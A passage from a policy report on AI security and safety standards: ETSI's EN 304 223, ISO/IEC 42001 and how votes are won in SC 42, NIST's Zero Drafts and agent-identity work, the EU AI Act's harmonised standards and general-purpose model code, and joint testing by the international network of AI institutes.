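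The standard is also only a baseline. techUK describes its contents as "minimum-security measures", and some of them can be interpreted broadly. For example, Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights could be confidential. A supplier that relied on passwords and a locked server room could claim to meet this requirement, and so could one that had prepared for theft by a foreign intelligence service. Still, the baseline is more specific to AI than anything the American export programme requires, and a ministry could ask for it in a contract today.

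Safety is a bigger omission. The UK government ruled safety, ethics and bias out of scope because other teams were responsible for them, and in one provision it replaced the word "safety" with "security". The phone company's model could resist every attack and still wrongly tell callers that they can cancel their contracts for free, and that mistake would not breach the standard.

ETSI (2026) has announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI and cover deepfakes and misinformation. The report would widen the subject somewhat but would not test whether a model gives good advice. The standard's narrow scope probably helped it move quickly, since security agencies in 18 countries had already agreed on the groundwork. Allies that also want a safety standard would have to write it separately, and it would probably take longer.

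The objection that ETSI is a regional body is partly valid. Its more than 900 member organisations come from over 60 countries, so American and Asian companies can take part in drafting. But the EU recognises ETSI as one of its three official standards organisations, and only European national bodies vote on a European Standard. Japan's standards body, for example, had no vote on EN 304 223. The text might therefore fail the WTO's open-membership test for an international standard.

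Europe also played a smaller part in writing the text than the name "European standard" suggests. Among the organisations that gave their location in the British consultation, 54 per cent were from the United Kingdom, 26 per cent from North America, 11 per cent from Asia and only 7 per cent from the rest of Europe.

Singapore's use of the device standard suggests that governments outside Europe will adopt an ETSI text if they find it useful, even without the legal standing that a vote at ISO could give it.

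## ISO/IEC 42001 and how votes are won in international standards bodies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. A supplier that meets it can get a certificate from an independent certifier. It has the open international origin that ETSI's faster European text may lack. However, it covers how the supplier is managed and sets no test for the model the supplier sells. Allies that want a stricter text with the same standing will have to win votes in a committee where China and the United States have one vote each.

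### A standard for managing AI

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. If an American company sold a hosted model that decided claims for a Japanese insurer, it would have to:

1. choose which products and offices the system covers, and adopt an AI policy
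2. assess the risks, including effects on people outside the company, such as customers whose claims the model wrongly refuses
3. choose controls for those risks, compare them with the 38 listed in an annex, and explain in writing which of the 38 it leaves out
4. apply the controls and keep records
5. audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong

The company decides much of the content. Its procedure might require staff to test every new version on 2,000 old claims and release it only if it decides at least 95 per cent of them correctly. The company chooses that figure itself, because the standard contains no pass mark for models. An auditor can check that the procedure exists, that staff followed it for the March version, and that someone looked into the failures, but would not normally rerun the test.

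### What the certificate proves

Certifiers usually study the company's documents, then interview staff and inspect a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and the company can release any number of models during that time. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, 17 months before it released Fable 5. The certificate is some evidence that the company had procedures for building and testing its later models, but it cannot show whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

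This makes ISO/IEC 42001 almost the opposite of the Common Criteria, whose certificates each cover one version of a product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid through every product update because it does not describe the product. A well-organised company could set itself a low target, meet the standard and still sell a poor model. European experts have judged the standard insufficient on its own for the EU's AI Act.

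The Japanese insurer should also read the certificate's scope, since a company can certify one division and leave out another. The insurer would learn more from the company's written explanation of its controls and the test records for the version it is buying, but it would have to ask for both in the contract.

In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. It requires their audit teams to understand AI as well as auditing, and it has rules for calculating how long an audit should take. Helmut Kurth had complained that the Common Criteria arrangement never specified how competent its laboratories had to be, a problem ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to avoid. An auditor who understands AI might notice that all 2,000 test claims came from one city. That would still be a finding about the company's procedure, and nobody outside the company would have tested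 the model.

### The committee and its timetable

ISO/IEC 42001 was written by JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017 to write AI standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the committee's secretariat, and its chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Each country's national standards body casts one vote. ANSI, which casts the US vote, is a private organisation, while China's national body is a government agency, so the US government has less direct control over its country's vote than the Chinese government does.

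National bodies can join the committee as participating members, which must vote, or as observers. An archived ISO page shows 31 participating members and 16 observers at the end of 2020.

The procedure is in the *Directives, Part 1*, of ISO/IEC (2026), whose latest edition took effect on 5 October.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
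| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed length |
| Committee | Members comment until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The chair can skip the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. ISO usually estimates about three years for a new standard, and the new rules make that a limit. ISO (2026) told its members in May that a project will be cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to 12 months. A supplier that replaced its model every six weeks would release 26 versions in 36 months.

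Much of the bargaining happens before the vote. National bodies appoint the experts in the working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. The chair has to try to resolve such opposition, but opponents do not have a veto.

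### Why 21 votes to 9 is a defeat

A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical comments.

If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a result of 21 to 9 meets the two-thirds test, because 70 per cent are in favour. It fails the quarter test, because 30 per cent are against. The draft's supporters could rescue it in several ways:

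| What changes | For | Against | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 9 | 30% | Fails |
| One opponent switches sides | 22 | 8 | 27% | Fails |
| Two opponents abstain | 21 | 7 | 25% | Passes |
| Two opponents give no technical comments | 21 | 7 | 25% | Passes |
| Six countries outside the committee vote in favour | 27 | 9 | 25% | Passes |

The last row is possible because every national body may vote at the enquiry and approval stages, even if it took no part in the committee. Persuading two opponents to abstain has the same effect as finding six new supporters. A well-organised group would do both, and would attach technical comments to its own negative votes.

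Votes from outside the committee cannot make up for a lack of support within it. If participating members voted 19 to 11 in favour of a draft and 20 other countries all voted for it, only 22 per cent of all votes would be against. The draft would still fail, because 63 per cent support among participating members is too low.

### What an allied group could carry or block

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration could block a draft much more easily than they could pass one. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. In a vote of 30, eight votes would defeat a draft, but passing one would take 23, which is 13 more than the signatories have. If 40 countries voted, the ten could not block a draft on their own, because they would have exactly a quarter of the votes. China would need seven partners to block a draft in a vote of 30.

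These figures hold only if all ten national bodies vote the same way, which is a big assumption because each is supposed to take account of all the interests in its country, including companies that sell to China or use Chinese models.

Starting a project is also hard without wider support. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a proposal, and in a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts. The allies could easily find five countries with experts, but if 30 members voted, they would need 20 in favour.

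If their draft failed, the committee could still turn it into a technical specification, a less formal document meant for subjects that are still developing. This requires approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so the text that failed with 21 votes for and 9 against could pass. A specification can contain requirements, and a buyer could put it in a contract. But ISO/IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard, so China and its partners could publish one too.

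### Security and testing standards so far

ISO and IEC have several projects on AI security and testing, but none yet gives a foreign buyer a certificate for a model's behaviour. The information security committee, SC 27, had a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 ready for voting in 2025. It covers threats to AI systems such as poisoned training data. It is guidance, so a company could follow it but not be certified against it. SC 42 has been developing a testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes a part on red teaming. ISO and IEC have also begun ISO/IEC 25959, the project on measuring attackers' skill.

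Industry-specific committees are doing some of the safety work. A list of new projects from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) includes two February proposals on AI safety in road vehicles, one on definitions and the other on general requirements. Agreement may be easier within a single industry, since car makers, for example, already share an idea of what a dangerous failure is.

### American strategy

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House tells agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, but Scott and Pan point out that the plan doesn't explain what the United States wants those bodies to do. NIST has the more practical task of preparing American proposals, which it does through two main projects.

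In March 2025 NIST began a pilot called Zero Drafts. It collects public comments on a topic, writes as complete a draft standard as it can, revises it, and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. This is meant to save time in committee and to involve people who would never attend an ISO meeting. NIST offered four topics and chose two:

- what developers should publish about their models and datasets
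- how to test and evaluate AI systems

The draft on documentation came out in July 2026, 16 months after the pilot began, and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST planned at least one more revision before submitting the text, so the time saved in committee has to be weighed against the time spent beforehand. A standard list of facts about each model would help a ministry compare two suppliers, but the ministry would still have to trust what the suppliers wrote.

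The draft on testing will be a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements, and will not concentrate on particular test methods. NIST's separate evaluation framework from August similarly helps organisations design their own assessments instead of using the same test for everyone, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This approach is sensible for a company testing a model for its own purposes. It is less useful to allies that want to accept one another's results, because two laboratories that each design their own test may not measure the same thing.

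NIST's other project, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began on 17 February 2026. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing software or buying goods. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. For the standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines.

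The work on identity is the most advanced. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a concept paper in February drew more than 600 responses, and that NIST published ten principles based on them on 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity separate from that of the person it works for. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. An auditor could check several of these principles with a technical test, so they would suit an export standard better than a broad promise of responsible AI. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

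Scott and Pan want the United States to take the agent initiative to ISO with its allies, but some of NIST's language may make that harder. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the aim as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". According to NIST slides (2026), CAISI, the centre in charge, is meant to shape the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. A national standards body in Brazil or Indonesia reading this could reasonably wonder whether a NIST draft served its own country's users or American exporters.

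### China's part in the committee

China is a full member of SC 42 and hosted the committee's first plenary meeting in 2018. In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan on global AI governance that supports writing standards on safety, industry and ethics through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. This approach suits China because it has a vote in all three bodies but is not a member of Pax Silica.

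*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University report, compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It similarly recommends setting international standards by consensus and avoiding duplicate ones. A Chinese government research institute led the section on China, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, paid for the project. The recommendation is common and may well be right, but the report is not neutral evidence about what China does in committee.

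American claims about Chinese influence need similar care. The AI Action Plan says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Scott and Pan mention submissions that China co-authored for a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Neither source shows that China has changed the content of an SC 42 standard against the wishes of other members. Showing this would require comparing successive drafts with each country's comments and votes. Outsiders can't easily do this, because the committee's working documents are open only to people with an account.

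On the documented facts, it would be odd to describe SC 42 as under Chinese control. Chinese and American experts are both among the editors of ISO/IEC 25959. An editor has some influence over wording but must follow the working group's instructions. The American secretariat has a more important formal role than the editors. It collects the comments on each committee draft and proposes what to do next, and the chair decides when to put the draft to a vote. The rules require the secretariat and the chair to set national interests aside, and no public evidence suggests that they have failed to.

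### A finished text or an open draft

Allies could write a complete standard among themselves and then ask ISO and IEC to adopt it. The new Directives make this fairly easy. Any participating member can propose an existing document if its publisher agrees, and so can certain outside organisations with a formal link to the committee. ETSI is one of these organisations, so it could propose its own AI security standard, EN 304 223.

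The committee first holds a four-week vote on whether to consider the document, which must be approved by two-thirds of the participating members voting. If it passes, the document goes to the ordinary 12-week enquiry vote, and staff then have six weeks to publish it. Without delays between steps, the process would take 22 weeks. A new consortium of allied companies could also apply for the right to submit documents, but the vote on its application would add eight weeks.

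This route is faster and allows stricter requirements. A small group that already agrees can write that an independent laboratory "shall" attack every major version of a model before release. In an open working group, countries without such laboratories would probably object, and the editors might change "shall" to "should" or let the supplier's own staff do the work. The softer text might then pass by 28 votes to 2, but a buyer would learn much less from a supplier's claim to have met it.

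The adoption route also has a serious weakness, because nobody can amend the text during the process. If the chair accepts that a technical comment requires an immediate change, the adoption ends even if the document has won the vote. The text can then go through the normal process only if its sponsor agreed to that at the start. Opponents may therefore need only one good technical objection to stop an adoption. If an American chair dismissed a reasonable objection from China, other countries would have some grounds for calling the result one bloc's rule.

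A proposal's content also matters, because ISO/IEC tell committees not to favour the requirements of particular countries when others have different needs, and to drop a project if no text could work around the world. A ban on suppliers from "countries of concern", like the one in the American export programme, could hardly meet that condition, but a rule that suppliers publish a hash of every downloadable model could, because it works the same way in every country.

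Open drafting gives more countries a reason to use the resulting standard. A government whose experts helped to write it already understands it and has had a chance to remove requirements its own companies could not meet. As a compromise, NIST writes a thorough draft first but expects standards bodies to change it. For testing a model's behaviour, where experts still disagree about methods, that seems better than a text other countries can only accept or reject.

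For narrow matters, such as how to publish and sign a hash, the allies could reasonably use the adoption route. They could also apply their own stricter text while the committee worked. The WTO rule on using international standards does not cover what ministries buy for themselves, so ten health ministries could put the same laboratory test in their contracts next year without a vote in an international standards body.

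## The EU AI Act's standards and what they ask of foreign suppliers

The European Union's AI Act gives legal force to the kind of requirements that ISO and ETSI leave voluntary. It became law in August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere that supply AI to the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A foreign company can show that it complies by following European standards written for the purpose. Only one of the main standards is ready, and the rules it supports won't apply until December 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing separate rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

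### Selling a hiring tool in Germany

Suppose a company in Chicago makes software that ranks job applicants, and a German supermarket chain wants to use it. The Act treats recruitment as a "high-risk" use, since a biased or faulty ranking can cost people jobs. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to do the following before it sells the software in the EU:

- find and reduce risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights
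- use suitable data for training and testing, and check it for bias
- write technical documentation, and instructions for the supermarket
- build in automatic logs and a way for staff to overrule the ranking
- make the software accurate, robust and secure
- run a quality management system, meaning the procedures that keep all this working

The company then checks its own product against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the software in an EU database. It also needs a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

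Article 43 of the Act lets makers of recruitment software assess their own products, so no outside laboratory takes part. Only some products, including many medical devices, must be assessed by a third party, called a "notified body". The supermarket therefore gets a supplier's declaration, much as it would with an American export package, but under the Act a German authority can demand the documents behind the declaration and order the product off the market.

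If the Chicago company built its tool on another developer's model, the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to sign a written agreement on the information and technical access the Chicago company needs to comply. This applies even if the developer gives the model away under an open licence. But if the company had adapted a finished AI system whose supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, that supplier would not have to hand over its documentation.

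### How a standard comes to satisfy the law

The Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, but it doesn't specify how many applications from people over 50 the Chicago company's data must include. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such detail. The Commission requests them, and two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee, JTC 21. European national standards bodies then comment and vote on the drafts. These bodies include Britain's BSI, although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

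A published standard gains legal effect only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission cites it after checking that it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A German inspector who doubted the hiring tool would have to show what was wrong with it. A company could use its own methods instead, but would have to prove that they were good enough.

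The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A company that follows a standard on logging, for example, is not presumed to meet the Act's requirements on bias in training data.

### One standard cited, others in draft

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Three other standards that the Chicago company would want are still drafts.

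| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited, so the presumption applies |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national bodies for comment and voting in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |

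EN 18286 is the easiest of these standards for a company to meet without improving its product. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, by requiring procedures for developing and maintaining AI systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which also covers management procedures, is not enough to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, though many suppliers had hoped it would be. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) explains that the international standard was not written around the specific legal duties in Article 17. For example, a provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including its conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement. Article 17 also requires procedures for designing, verifying and validating each high-risk system, whereas a company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own aims. BSI sells training and certification, so it benefits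 when a new standard appears, but its comparison with the legal text is easy to check. A company with the ISO certificate has probably already done a good part of the work that Article 17 requires.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The committee planned to send out the cybersecurity draft in August 2025, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that it did so more than eight months late. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

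Part of the explanation is that the standards build on consensus among a substantial number of stakeholders, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre says. The committee also had to write some texts from scratch. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls EN 18286 "home-grown" because it did not start as an ISO document. Some people outside the process distrust it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into one about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it.

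In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier vote was positive. If it does, comments from the earlier vote have to wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 had a final vote anyway, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

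The EU eventually postponed its deadlines through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for recruitment software were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

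The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard came out at the end of May 2027 and took as long to be cited, companies would then have about three months to adapt their products to it.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the high-risk rules generally apply to products already on sale before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The supermarket could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2028 that had never gone through the process described above, and it should ask which rules the supplier has followed.

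Missing standards are a bigger problem for some physical products. A toymaker can often assess its own toy if it follows harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, if the toy contains high-risk AI, the toymaker can still assess it only by also following standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until a full set exists, a Japanese maker of such a toy would have to pay a notified body to assess it.

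### The code of practice for general-purpose models

People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, so its developer can't assess it for hiring alone. The Act's separate rules for such models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

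Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the weights openly doesn't remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

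There is no harmonised standard for these models yet, but providers can use a voluntary code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a provider writes a framework for assessing and limiting the risks, applies it to each model, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

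The chapter also requires the provider to decide who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. If the risk is that a model helps hackers, the head of the product might own it, a separate team might monitor it, internal auditors might check the work of both, and a board committee might oversee them all. Six American companies promised something similar in the White House accord of September 2026, but the European code supports duties that a regulator can enforce.

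The code lets providers set many of their own limits. Two providers could both follow it and still allow their models to give different amounts of help with a cyberattack, so a buyer can infer little about how safe a particular model is from its provider's signature.

The first 26 signatories of the code included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic has also signed. Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

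Companies that refuse to sign the GPAI Code of Practice must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, which it says means less paperwork and more predictability for them (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

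Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

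If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can test the model, demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. Rules on how providers must give the Commission access and how it chooses outside experts took effect on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

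In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. It had not named the recipients, and there is no public record so far of a fine or a finding against a model provider. This is unsurprising after four months, but it means outsiders cannot yet judge how thorough the checks are.

A company that builds on someone else's model can at least complain to the AI Office. If the Chicago firm's supplier refused to explain its model's limitations, the firm could use the dedicated complaint channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The supermarket would normally complain about the hiring tool to a German authority, but it would go to the AI Office if one company had made both the tool and the underlying model.

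Although the Commission can take a model off the European market, it can't ensure that one stays available there. In early June 2026 the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The American suspension came days later.

### Could an American laboratory do the testing?

Article 39 of the Act lets a foreign organisation act as a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation meets European requirements or an equivalent. An accredited laboratory in Texas therefore can't qualify without an agreement between the EU and the US, even if it meets the requirements. There is no public sign yet of an agreement that covers the AI Act.

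The article doesn't affect the hiring tool, which doesn't require a notified body. It matters more for a product such as an American medical device that contains AI, whose maker would otherwise have to use a notified body in Europe.

The closest thing to a negotiation concerns cybersecurity. In August 2025 the United States and the EU issued a statement on trade, the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union Framework* (US Department of Commerce), often called the Turnberry deal. It confirms that American bodies can assess radio equipment, including its cybersecurity, for the European market under a 1998 agreement. The two sides also say they "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity", but they set no deadline and do not mention AI models.

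Progress on the cybersecurity agreement has been slow. In May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital companies, said there was an "urgent need to start working" on it. The European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151 the following month (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*), but no cybersecurity agreement has been announced since. Canada is at a similar stage. In December 2025, it and the EU agreed to begin exploratory technical talks on recognising each other's cybersecurity assessments of connected products (Government of Canada, 2025, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*).

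In *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE proposes that officials start by comparing American and European requirements and test methods for a few kinds of product, then accept each other's test results where the requirements and methods match. The first trial would use the 1998 agreement. If the Chicago company also sold a wireless terminal for video interviews, an American laboratory could check the terminal's passwords and software updates once for both markets. The association has an interest in the plan because its members would save money, but similarly narrow recognition has worked before, as with Singapore's labels for connected devices.

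A cybersecurity agreement could also help with the AI Act indirectly. The Omnibus provides that a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. If the United States and the EU recognised each other's tests under that law, an American supplier could use the same test result for both laws. This would probably work better for software installed on the supermarket's own computers than for a hosted service, which the Cyber Resilience Act covers less fully.

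### Trade barrier or assurance?

American officials and companies often describe European digital rules as trade barriers. The joint statement commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though it doesn't say whether the AI Act counts as one. Brussels has said its rules are non-negotiable but that it will involve the American government in how it applies them, according to Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026).

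Part of the complaint is fair. The Chicago company might already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that customers in Japan and Brazil accept, and would still have to rework its procedures for Europe. That cost would be harder for a firm with 20 employees to absorb than for Microsoft. The United States could invoke the WTO rule on using international standards where it applies. The rule makes an exception for inappropriate standards, and the EU could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting applicants' rights. The EU is probably right, but its case would be stronger if it had also taken its own draft to ISO.

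However, the Act imposes the same duties on European suppliers. A Munich company selling a rival hiring tool has the same duties as the Chicago company, and Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI. Unlike any voluntary standard, the Act also lets a German authority investigate and penalize the Chicago company if its declaration turns out to be false, so the supermarket doesn't have to prove the case alone in an American court.

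For high-risk products, though, this assurance is still a year away, and for hiring tools it will rest mainly on the supplier's own assessment. A small authority with few AI specialists might review very few files. The argument for the Act is stronger for general-purpose models, where an office with the power to test them is already asking questions. The argument that the Act is a trade barrier is strongest where a foreign company has to pay a European body to repeat a test that a competent laboratory in its own country has already done. Mutual recognition could remove the need for the second test.

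### What recognition can and cannot settle

Recognition works when two governments want to know the same fact, but it can't resolve a disagreement about how to act on a fact they already accept.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the supermarket, and the tool shortlists 200 of the men and 150 of the women. Any competent laboratory can report that the tool shortlists women at three-quarters of the men's rate. A long-standing American guideline treats a rate below four-fifths as a possible sign of discrimination. The AI Act sets no such threshold, so the German authority could accept an American laboratory's count and still decide for itself whether the gap was acceptable.

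| Subject | What a foreign laboratory could establish | What the EU would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interview terminal | Whether a stranger can log in with a default password | Very little, once both sides have the same requirement |
| Hiring bias | What share of men and women the tool shortlists | How large a gap is acceptable |
| Help with hacking | How often a model completes a test attack | How much risk is acceptable |
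| Emotion recognition | How often the software names an applicant's mood correctly | Whether employers may use it at all |

The Act bans most software that infers people's emotions at work, and the Commission applies the ban to job interviews. A certificate showing 99 per cent accuracy would not make banned software legal.

Even factual tests can be difficult to share. The Omnibus lets a provider use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias, but forbids the provider from passing that data to anyone else. An American laboratory probably could not repeat the Chicago company's test on the same records. It would have to use other data or check the method instead.

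American and European values overlap more on some subjects than the politics suggests. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* cites a California law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and a nearly identical New York law. Both resemble the safety and security chapter of the European code. The article advises Europeans to propose joint work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, and to avoid the label "AI safety".

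Hiring bias would be a harder place to start, because the AI Act makes checking for bias a legal duty, while in 2025 NIST told its partner scientists to drop "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Some American auditors do know how to measure bias, since New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools.

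## Joint testing by the international network of AI institutes

Before one government can rely on another's AI tests, both need to know that their laboratories would get the same result from the same model. A network of government AI institutes has been working on this since November 2024 and has run three joint exercises. The exercises provided more evidence about testing methods than about the models, and they showed that the choice of grader alone can change a score by ten points or more.

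### Ten members and a new name

The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, describes the members as technical organisations. They compare methods and publish guidance, but accepting one another's results, as Rasser proposes, would be a further step.

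In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably also played a part. According to the German Marshall Fund, "AI safety" had become a contentious term in the United States, and the Commerce Department had turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The United States stayed in the network, but NIST says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

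The new name also describes the kind of finding governments can most easily share, because each can use the same measurement and still set its own limit on risk.

### Three exercises

| Findings published | Models | Test | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Questions on general knowledge, maths and short texts | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore |
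| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | All except the United States |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages | All except the United States |
| July 2025 | Two other unnamed models | 119 hacking puzzles | Run by the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia, with analysis by three others |

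The last two rows describe the two halves of one exercise. The United States is missing from both 2025 reports, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of one set of puzzles.

The 2024 trial used a downloadable model from Meta, so the members could in principle all run the same file. NIST describes the trial as a starting point for discussing methods, and it was not meant to produce new safety findings. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, concluded that multilingual testing was possible but that the members needed to align their methods. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that even minor differences in method, and the techniques used to optimise the model, could affect the results.

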